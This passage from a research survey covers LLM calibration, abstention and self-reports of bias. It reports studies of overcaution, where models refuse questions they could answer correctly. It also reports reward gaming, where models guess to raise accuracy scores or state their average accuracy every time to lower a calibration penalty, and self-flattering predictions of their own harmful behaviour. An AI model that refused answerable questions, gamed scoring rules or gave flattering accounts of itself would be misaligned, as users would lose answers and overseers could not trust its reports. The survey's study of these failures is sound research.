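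The evidence for the circuit is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and most of the successful interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Anthropic's researchers conclude that they have found only part of the circuit and suggest that more advanced models may have more sophisticated mechanisms.

### Probes

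A probe is a small classifier, usually a weighted sum of the values in one layer, that learns to predict whether the model's answer will be right. Researchers train it on questions on which they have already marked the model's answers right or wrong. Training a probe leaves the language model unchanged, unlike training for P(IK), so it is a better test of what information the model already contained.

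Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe on the internal values of a 4-billion-parameter model. Before the model wrote any code, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.88 whether its solution to a programming task would work. Longer task descriptions tend to mean harder tasks, and predicting from length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66. After Di Cicco removed the effect of length from the internal values, the probe still reached 0.84.

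Other clues in the question can also make a probe look better than it is. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five small Qwen models to predict whether ten sampled answers would vary more than usual. For questions about facts, the probes usually began to work about 5% of the way through the network. But in 9 of 11 tests, a classifier using only the question's words did at least as well as the probe at that depth. At their best depth, the probes beat the word-based classifier in all 11 tests, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.81, though choosing the best of 21 depths somewhat inflates that advantage.

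*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a gray zone where a model's internal values for questions it can answer overlap with those for questions it can't. The paper uses probes to exclude questions in this zone when training a model to abstain.

### Which signal works best

Ghosh and colleagues compared the three signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. They also measured resolution, which is high if accuracy differs greatly between answers with high and low confidence. After adjustment on separate questions, the results were:

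| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 3.7% | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 5.0% | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 7.0% | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error but was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its adjusted values stayed fairly close to 28%, the average accuracy. Giving every answer 28% confidence would produce perfect calibration, zero resolution and a Brier score of 0.20.

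Stated confidence also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models rated their confidence at 90 or more in 87% of cases. Ghosh and colleagues then let the models pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Under those rules, answering scores better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90% confidence.

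Larger models that reason at length before answering do better. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three such models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on 17 tasks. They compared stated confidence, agreement among samples, and the average of the two. The mean AUROCs were:

| Subjects | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples |
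|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Other STEM | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Here stated confidence beat agreement on average, the reverse of Ghosh and colleagues' result. Del and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may already consider and discard several solutions within one sample, which would make further samples less informative. Combining both signals from two samples gave a better ranking than using either signal alone with eight.

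Agreement among sampled answers may still be the better choice when the user needs calibrated percentages. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of questions. In most cases, agreement had a lower calibration error than stated confidence.

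They also corrected a bias in the usual way of measuring agreement. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often in the long run. In batches of ten samples, the more common answer averages a 62% share, because chance usually makes the split uneven. Wang and colleagues therefore pick the most common answer from one batch and measure its share in another, which brings the average back to 50%.

Commercial models vary widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.10 (lower is better). It would have scored 0.18 by stating 76% for every answer, so its stated confidence helped to identify errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time and scored 0.37, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 55%.

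P(True) is not a dependable substitute. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested a Gemini model on questions about tables and found an AUROC of 0.81 for its stated confidence but 0.51 for its P(True).

Stated confidence takes the least computing, since it adds only a few words to an answer. A probe also takes little computing once trained, but developers need labeled examples and access to the model's internals. Sampling needs neither, but ten samples take about ten times as much computing as one. The extra computing is substantial for reasoning models, which may write thousands of words before each answer.

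The signals also differ in how well they work on unfamiliar subjects. In Del and colleagues' tests, the confidence that models stated in a single sample had an AUROC of 0.79 on one large set of mathematics questions but only 0.57 on law. They note that much of this kind of model's reasoning training is on mathematics. Probes can lose accuracy on questions that differ from those used to train them, as Farquhar and colleagues found with a similar classifier. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it does not learn from labeled examples, but it misses errors that the model repeats.

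A probe can catch some of those repeated errors. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, probes had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy. But a probe learns from answers that people have marked right or wrong, and if those people share a misconception, the probe will learn to treat the false answer as correct.

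## Training and testing language models to admit ignorance

Chatbot users usually see only an answer or a statement that the model doesn't know, without any probe readings or entropy scores. Developers would like models to produce that statement whenever their answer is likely to be wrong, but the usual ways of training and testing models discourage this.

### Errors that follow from pre-training

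A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, a stage called pre-training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this stage leads to false statements even if everything in the collection is true.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example. No pattern links a person's name to a date, so a model can learn a birthday only from text that gives it. A model that imitates text well will state birthdays about as often as people do, including some for people whose birthdays were not in its training text. It cannot distinguish the right date for these people from the 364 wrong ones, so almost all of the birthdays it states for them will be false.

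Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next item will be one a sample does not contain as the share of items in the sample that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom make mistakes about Einstein's birthday or a country's capital, which appear many times.

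The general version of the argument compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test made up half of true statements from the text and half of random false ones. To sort them, count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers. With V as the number of valid answers, Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate of the model's own statements ≥ 2 × share of the test sorted wrongly − V/E − δ

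A birthday missing from the training text has one correct answer (V = 1) and 364 wrong ones (E = 364). The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the sorting labels them all false. Half of the test consists of true dates, so the sorting is wrong 50% of the time. The lower bound on the model's error rate is then 2 × 50% − 1/364, or about 99.7%, the same as the error rate from picking a date at random.

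The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the cutoff and how often they occur in the text. It is zero in the birthday example. Pre-training keeps δ small because a model with a large gap could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration. This kind of calibration concerns how well the model imitates text, so a model can lose it and still state its confidence accurately.

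A model can avoid these errors only if δ grows. For example, a program could answer from a fixed database, do sums with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would imitate text poorly. We should therefore expect a model that only imitates text to hallucinate, though later training could in principle remove the hallucinations. Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough, because those words would reflect what the writers didn't know rather than what the model doesn't know.

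Some errors have causes other than rarity. Invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, even though people mention books and articles in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way networks store titles. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Such models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. A related model answered correctly after spelling the word out.

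### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Developers train models further after pre-training, partly to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that many falsehoods remain because the tests developers use to compare models count only right answers. A model that says "I don't know" scores the same as one that answers wrongly, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and have a 20% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. The first abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 8 more right and 32 wrong, and scores 68, so a developer who goes by accuracy will choose it.

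*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. Of ten widely used tests the paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still rate an abstention below a passable answer with invented details.

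Their remedy is to score a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If the model is right with probability p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t leaves the sign unchanged and gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when p is greater than t, which is Chow's rule with t equal to 1 − d. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for 75%, but the formula yields 3, the figure used in 2026.) A penalty of 1 would cut the guessing model's score from 68 to 36 and leave the cautious model's at 60.

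Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams. Kalai and colleagues build on it by stating the penalty in each question, because how confident a model should be before it answers depends on the use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. With the penalty stated, a model can abstain when a wrong guess would be harmful and guess otherwise.

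They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it abstained. Without a stated rule, this safeguard cut the errors of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from about 28% of questions to 9%, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have rejected it. With the rule stated, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models at every penalty. (When the penalty was zero, the models used it to pick the better of the two answers.)

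The result shows that a useful safeguard would score better under a different scoring rule, but not whether developers would then produce more reliable models. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, so a model also has to judge how serious an error would be. The four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

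### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

A direct way to teach a model to abstain is fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of chosen examples. The developer asks the model questions with known answers, then trains it to give the same answer where it was right and to say "I don't know" where it failed. R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, is one such method. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes it as building examples around the apparent boundary of a model's knowledge.

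Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to try a version in which the training target also depends on a threshold stated in the prompt. For each of about 2,300 trivia questions, Moon estimated the chance that the model's answer was right from the model's P(True) score, corrected against known answers. The target was the model's answer if this estimate exceeded the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. The training prompts used thresholds of 50% and 90%.

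On 1,000 new questions, the fine-tuned model answered 31% of them at the 50% threshold and almost none at 90%. At 30%, a threshold not used in its training, it answered only 17%, although a lower threshold should have made it answer more. At 75% it answered 1%. It withheld about 95% of the correct answers for which Moon's estimate was above the threshold.

The abstention also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", the share of questions answered at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to more than 90%. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should: 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. Adding the same sentence undid this version's abstention too.

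Moon also checked whether OLMo 3 had learned about its own knowledge. A control version, trained on estimates of which questions a different model would get right, was about as good at choosing which questions to answer as the version trained on OLMo 3's own record. Both had probably learned which questions are hard for models in general. When Moon repeated the experiment on another open model, Qwen2.5-7B, training on the model's own record worked better than training on the other model's, and fine-tuning raised its score at the 75% threshold from below the score for always abstaining to above it. This result comes from a single training run, but it shows that the failure on OLMo 3 does not happen with every model.

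Another approach, fine-tuning a model on facts it lacks, can backfire. Kalai and colleagues cite research by Gekhman and colleagues in which training on new information reduced hallucinations at first but later increased them.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two replies, and training makes similar replies more likely. OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Training on pairs judged by this ranking can teach a model that abstaining is better than being wrong. But it doesn't set how confident the model should be before it answers, because the ranking doesn't measure how much better abstaining is.

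According to Kalai and colleagues, preference training has reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. It can also inflate confidence. Moon compared four families of open models before and after preference training. On multiple-choice questions, their average confidence rose by about 9 points relative to accuracy, which barely changed. Temperature scaling removed most of the difference, so the training had mainly raised confidence without degrading the ranking of answers. All four families also scored better after preference training when the prompt stated a penalty for errors.

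Reinforcement learning can use the scoring rule as the reward. The model writes several replies to each question, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. Terven and colleagues set the reward at 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule multiplied by 1 − t. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, with several variants of the procedure, and none of the changes they compared produced consistent gains. Each run used only 504 questions, so larger runs might do better.

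A model can also learn to abstain every time, as Che and colleagues found in a 2026 study that Moon cites. If the threshold is 75% and the model is right half the time, its answers lose points on average, so training favours abstaining. Once the model always abstains, every reply earns 0, and training has no better reply to reinforce.

A fixed level of caution seems easier to teach than an adjustable one. Moon cites Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who found that a single model responded only weakly to different penalties in the prompt. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did much better, and at high penalties they beat a cutoff applied to confidence scores from outside the model. Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise found that after reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt, a model's decisions were insensitive to it.

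Developers can instead reward calibration, by having the model state a confidence q with each answer and using the Brier score as a penalty. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The average penalty is smallest when the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%. However, a model can also reduce its total penalty by stating its average accuracy every time. Moon saw something similar after fine-tuning OLMo 3 on target percentages, without reinforcement learning. In two of three runs, the model stated 29% for about 99% of its answers. This was better calibrated than its earlier near-certainty, but the percentages hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The same training on Qwen2.5-7B produced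 more varied percentages, which were useful for deciding when to abstain.

Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. On a set of trivia questions, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter based on the original model's P(True) released answers to 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. On a second set, which neither method had seen in training, the selector again beat the filter but scored lower than never answering would have.

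### Refusing answerable questions

The main drawback of all these methods is that models decline questions they could have answered correctly. Some of these refusals are intended. If the confidence threshold is 75%, a calibrated model should withhold ten answers that it is 60% confident in, even though about six would be right.

The loss is excessive when the withheld answers would have cleared the threshold, as about 95% of the eligible right answers did in Moon's first fine-tuning experiment. Users may not notice, because they can't tell an honest "I don't know" from an overcautious one. Testers can look for the difference by making the model answer anyway and checking how often it is right.

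### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Moon used such forced answers in a larger test of models as their developers had trained them. It covered 12 versions of small open models, from four families with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and used Kalai and colleagues' wording. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below the threshold. In half of the conditions, an extra line told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". On 500 questions, the average abstention rates were:

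| Prompt | No threshold stated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention by about 70 points at each threshold, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% never increased abstention on average. A tester who saw only the 91% result might have concluded that the models were following the 75% rule.

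Individual decisions were inconsistent too. Without the extra line, the models declined some questions at one threshold and answered them at a higher one. No fixed level of confidence can justify both decisions. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst model. Moon could not rule out that the stated threshold itself changed how confident a model was.

To test whether the models failed because they couldn't estimate their chances of being right, Moon showed them their own answers and supplied the probability that each was correct. A model told that its answer has a 70% chance of being right should give it when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. Yet when they had to estimate the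 probability themselves, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made them abstain only about 3 points more often, even with the extra line.

The extra line also made models refuse too often. At the 50% threshold, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions. When Moon made it answer those 483, it got 32% right, so it had withheld about 155 correct answers.

A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon corrected each model's P(True) against known answers and released only answers whose corrected value exceeded the threshold. On average, the program released answers to 46% of questions at the 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 82% to 89%. But the correction used known answers from the same question sets. When Moon fitted it on general trivia and applied it to a set that included many obscure subjects, the scores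 at the 75% threshold were lower than the score for always abstaining.

These models were small. The four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did abstain more as the threshold rose, so models may become better at responding to a stated rule with scale or training.

### Questions with no right answer

Other tests use questions that no model should answer. AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, includes questions that lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. According to *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), AbstentionBench found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. A likely cause is that reasoning training mostly uses problems with known solutions, on which abstaining never earns a reward.

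In their own test, Jung and Gonen ask models about things that do not exist. They made 62,411 names by recombining parts of real ones. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and parts of real event names formed "Delta Air train crash". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Since nothing true can be said about the invented subjects, the hallucination rate is the share of replies in which the model does not abstain. A later web search suggested that about 5% of a sample of the names did exist, but removing them did not change the findings.

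The phrasing of a question strongly affects how often models hallucinate. Six widely used open models hallucinated an average of 16.2% of the time when asked whether a thing existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what its name meant. The gap was wider for some other models. On invented technical terms, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated 6% of the time when asked whether the term existed and 42% when asked what it meant. A model can therefore have information that a term is unfamiliar and still answer as if it were real when the question assumes it is. This fits the earlier finding that familiarity features inside a network do not reliably control what it writes.

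Larger or more specialised models did not always perform better. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 made up meanings for 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for the 8-billion-parameter version. A version of Mistral trained on legal text had a hallucination rate of 90% on invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general version. However, a medical version of Gemma cut the rate on invented medical terms from 90% to 47%.

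Models trained to reason usually had higher rates than ordinary ones, which matches AbstentionBench's results. But letting OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer lowered its rate, from 55% to 41% on the meanings of terms. The training may therefore do more harm than the reasoning itself.

Declining to answer was not always a sign of self-knowledge. Jung and Gonen also asked the models about common, real subjects, and those that declined most often on invented names tended to decline more often on these too. They then read 64 replies in which a model had declined to describe an invented subject, and found that 11 contained some other falsehood. In one, Qwen 3 correctly answered that it knew of no Delta Air train crash, but then described a different incident that had not happened either.

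Users seldom ask about things that don't exist, but they do ask about obscure subjects. Jung and Gonen found that abstention rates on invented names correlated strongly with those on rare real subjects (0.78) and weakly with those on common ones (0.31). They also found that chatbots with web search often recognised that a name was invented because the search returned nothing. Search helps less when a rare subject returns a few results, and it can't be used where privacy rules forbid it.

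### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, measures knowledge and abstention together. The original set, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have no access to search and are told to answer only if they are confident.

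Another model sorts each reply into one of four groups. One question asks for the heat content of a type of coke, in million British thermal units per ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a statement that the model isn't sure counts as an abstention. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, the three measures are:

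- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. Because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, its scoring matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%. A model that always abstains scores 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models tested in November 2025, since only three scored above zero.

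The results at that time show how the measures can diverge. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement, gives the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus. The other two models' values in the last column follow from the formulas.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |

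Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index of any model, at 4.8. GPT-5 answered slightly more questions correctly (39%), but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or 49% of all questions, so its index was 39 − 49 = −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed least, but it answered too few questions correctly to score well.

Scores have since risen a great deal. As of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2, at its "Max" setting, first with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. This index is not directly comparable with the earlier one because the company revised the question set in October 2026. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so it does not explain the rise.

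Fable 5.2's hallucination rate can be calculated from its other two scores. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model was wrong on 79 − 67 = 12% of questions. It failed to get 21% right, so its hallucination rate was 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its "Medium" setting, had the lowest hallucination rate of any model listed, at 4%.

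Fable 5.2 therefore has the highest accuracy, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not. Its index rose far above that of Claude 4.1 Opus because it knows much more, while its hallucination rate is no lower. More knowledge leaves fewer questions that a model can get wrong, and recognising the limits of that knowledge reduces the errors on those questions. With a hallucination rate of 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy, while Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to 12%.

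Which kind of model is preferable depends on the cost of an error. Compare Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical model that has 50% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 4%, which makes it wrong on 2% of all questions:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold t | Fable 5.2 | Hypothetical cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | 43 | 44 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | 32 |

At a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 is clearly better. At 3 the two are about equal, and at 9 Fable 5.2 would do worse than a model that always abstains. This calculation assumes that Fable 5.2 would give the same replies under every penalty, but it might abstain more if the prompt stated a higher one.

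A low hallucination rate can also come from indiscriminate caution. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%, and a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. Accuracy doesn't distinguish overcaution from ignorance, because withholding a right answer lowers it as much as never having learned the fact. Telling them apart would require forcing the model to answer, as in Moon's test.

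## Whether language models can describe their own biases

When a model declines a question, a tester can make it answer and check the result. A bias is harder to check because it may not show in any single answer. Suppose a model approves 60% of loan applications from one group and 50% of equally good applications from another. Each decision may look reasonable, and the gap appears only when somebody counts many of them. Nobody can run such a count for every possible bias, so it would save a lot of work if the model could describe its biases when asked. What a model says about its own knowledge, behaviour or biases is called a self-report.

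### Habits that models can name

Some language models can describe habits they have recently learned, but not reliably. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that displayed a habit without describing it, and some of the models described the habit when asked about themselves. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, cite later work in which Wang and colleagues found this ability severely limited for habits that appear only after a narrow trigger, such as a rare word in the prompt.

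A model might also describe a habit correctly by guessing. Chatbots have a reputation for flattery, so "I tend to flatter people" is a good guess for any of them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) ruled out this kind of guess by using arbitrary preferences. They trained models to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might choose between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. They used random numbers to set how much each attribute mattered to him. The training examples showed which machine he would choose, but not these numbers.

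The researchers then worked out from the model's choices how much weight it gave each attribute, and asked it in separate conversations to state those weights. They compared the two sets by correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match in pattern, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a perfect reversal. After 1,000 training steps, a model with 32 billion parameters already chose well, but the correlation was only 0.25. By 3,000 steps it was 0.83, although no training example had asked for a self-report.

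Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well, but their reports stayed poor, and the correlation was negative for the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A model can therefore learn a habit thoroughly without being able to describe it.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

These models had just learned a set of artificial preferences, whereas Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can describe the behaviour they already have at release. Their nine evaluations covered behaviours including discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking rules. They tested six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran the last three both with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries in total.

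Each evaluation measures a model's behaviour under several conditions. One measures how often the model abandons a right answer when the user insists on a different one, across several academic subjects. The model predicts its rate for each subject, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. Suppose a model gives in on 10% of chemistry questions, 20% of history questions and 40% of law questions. Predictions of 30%, 40% and 60% would each be 20 points too high, but would still score 1 because they differ between subjects in the same way. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, which scores zero because it doesn't distinguish between them.

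The average results were:

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test items | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test items | 0.35 |
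| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The questions about AI agents in general are the main control. A model with special knowledge of itself should predict its own behaviour better when asked about itself. The predictions were instead slightly worse, though with the exact items the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. This comparison is a little unfair, since averaging reduces random error. A fairer check is to compare a single model's answers with its own behaviour and with that of other models. The average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

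Blandfort and Pawar also gave each model a record of its own measured behaviour under other conditions, which raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. When they gave the same records to a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, its predictions reached a correlation of 0.28, so the models had no advantage in interpreting their own records.

A low correlation could also mean that there was little to know. If every model finds the same subjects hard, knowing one model in particular adds nothing to knowing about models in general. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the behaviour was specific to each model with the formula

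model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56%. Estimates of the share ranged from about 4% for accuracy on exam questions to about 97% for rule-breaking by agents, so self-knowledge could have added a great deal on some evaluations.

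The discrimination evaluation also had a large model-specific share. Models made yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and parole for applicants of different ages, races and genders, and predicted which applicants they would favour. When models were given only a description, their predictions had a correlation of −0.11 with their decisions. When they were given the exact items, the correlation was 0.26, the same as for their predictions about AI agents in general.

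After Blandfort and Pawar removed the part of the behaviour that other models shared, answers based on the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with what remained. Most of this correlation came from the evaluations of discrimination and of giving in to users. It could reflect a little self-knowledge, or merely a careful reading of the items.

The more advanced models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, the correlation for their self-reports was 0.02 higher than for the smaller models, but the margin of error was wide enough that they could still be modestly better.

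### The flattering shift

The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more favourable answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When the models were given the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam questions, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves.

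Part of the shift may occur because models treat "Would you give in?" as a request for a statement of policy, and a question about 100 AI agents as a request for an estimate. A policy such as "I would not" amounts to a prediction of 0%. When Blandfort and Pawar compared different wordings, 72% of answers to the original question about the model itself were exactly zero, against 49% for the question about agents in general.

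When nobody can measure a model directly, the researchers recommend measuring a similar model or asking the model about AI agents in general. The general question predicts behaviour at least as well as asking the model about itself, and it removes much of the favourable bias. The researchers added the comparison behind the 15-point figure after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation. They predicted before the test that models would understate harmful behaviour, and the results confirmed this.

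### Training a model on its own record

Developers could try to teach a model about itself by training it on records of its behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar did with four open models. Each training example showed the model several similar questions and asked how many out of 100 like them it would answer "yes" to. The correct answer was the figure measured for that model, such as 83.

The researchers then tested whether the models could predict their bias towards saying yes, measured as how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when doing so means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". All four models became better at predicting this bias on types of question they had not trained on.

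The same network produces both the prediction and the behaviour, so training a model to predict that it will say yes to 83 out of 100 questions can also change how it answers them. If it then says yes to only 70, its prediction is out of date, and retraining it on the new figure could change its behaviour again. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem because prediction and behaviour agree only once training stops changing the behaviour.

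The effect varied between models. Gemma-4-31B's behaviour hardly changed, and its predictions fitted its old and new behaviour about equally well. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its behaviour before training and 0.85 with its behaviour after. Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed most, yet its predictions fitted its new behaviour better than its old.

The training also didn't help much elsewhere. On the discrimination evaluation, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports rose by 0.41. But the correlation between Gemma's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models also rose, by 0.12, so some of the gain came from Gemma becoming more typical. When the trained models were given the exact test items, their predictions showed no consistent improvement.

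### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, took a different approach. They trained one add-on to work with many models, so that it would learn how to report habits in general. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers attach to a network while leaving the network's own weights fixed. The method has six steps:

1. Choose a starting model, which was Llama 3.3 70B in most of the experiments.
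2. Make hundreds of copies and fine-tune each to have a known habit. One copy mentions tidal pools in any context, another downplays fire risks, and a third adds errors when asked to fix spelling.
3. For each copy, write first-person descriptions of its habit as answers to general questions, such as whether it does anything unusual.
4. Attach the same adapter to the different copies in turn, and adjust only the adapter until each copy describes its own habit.
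5. Collect reports from copies not used in step 4, have another model score their accuracy, and train the adapter to favour accurate reports over invented ones.
6. Attach the adapter to a new model made from the same starting model, and ask about its habits.

One adapter has to produce a different description for each copy, so it can succeed only by using differences between the copies, not by memorising a single answer.

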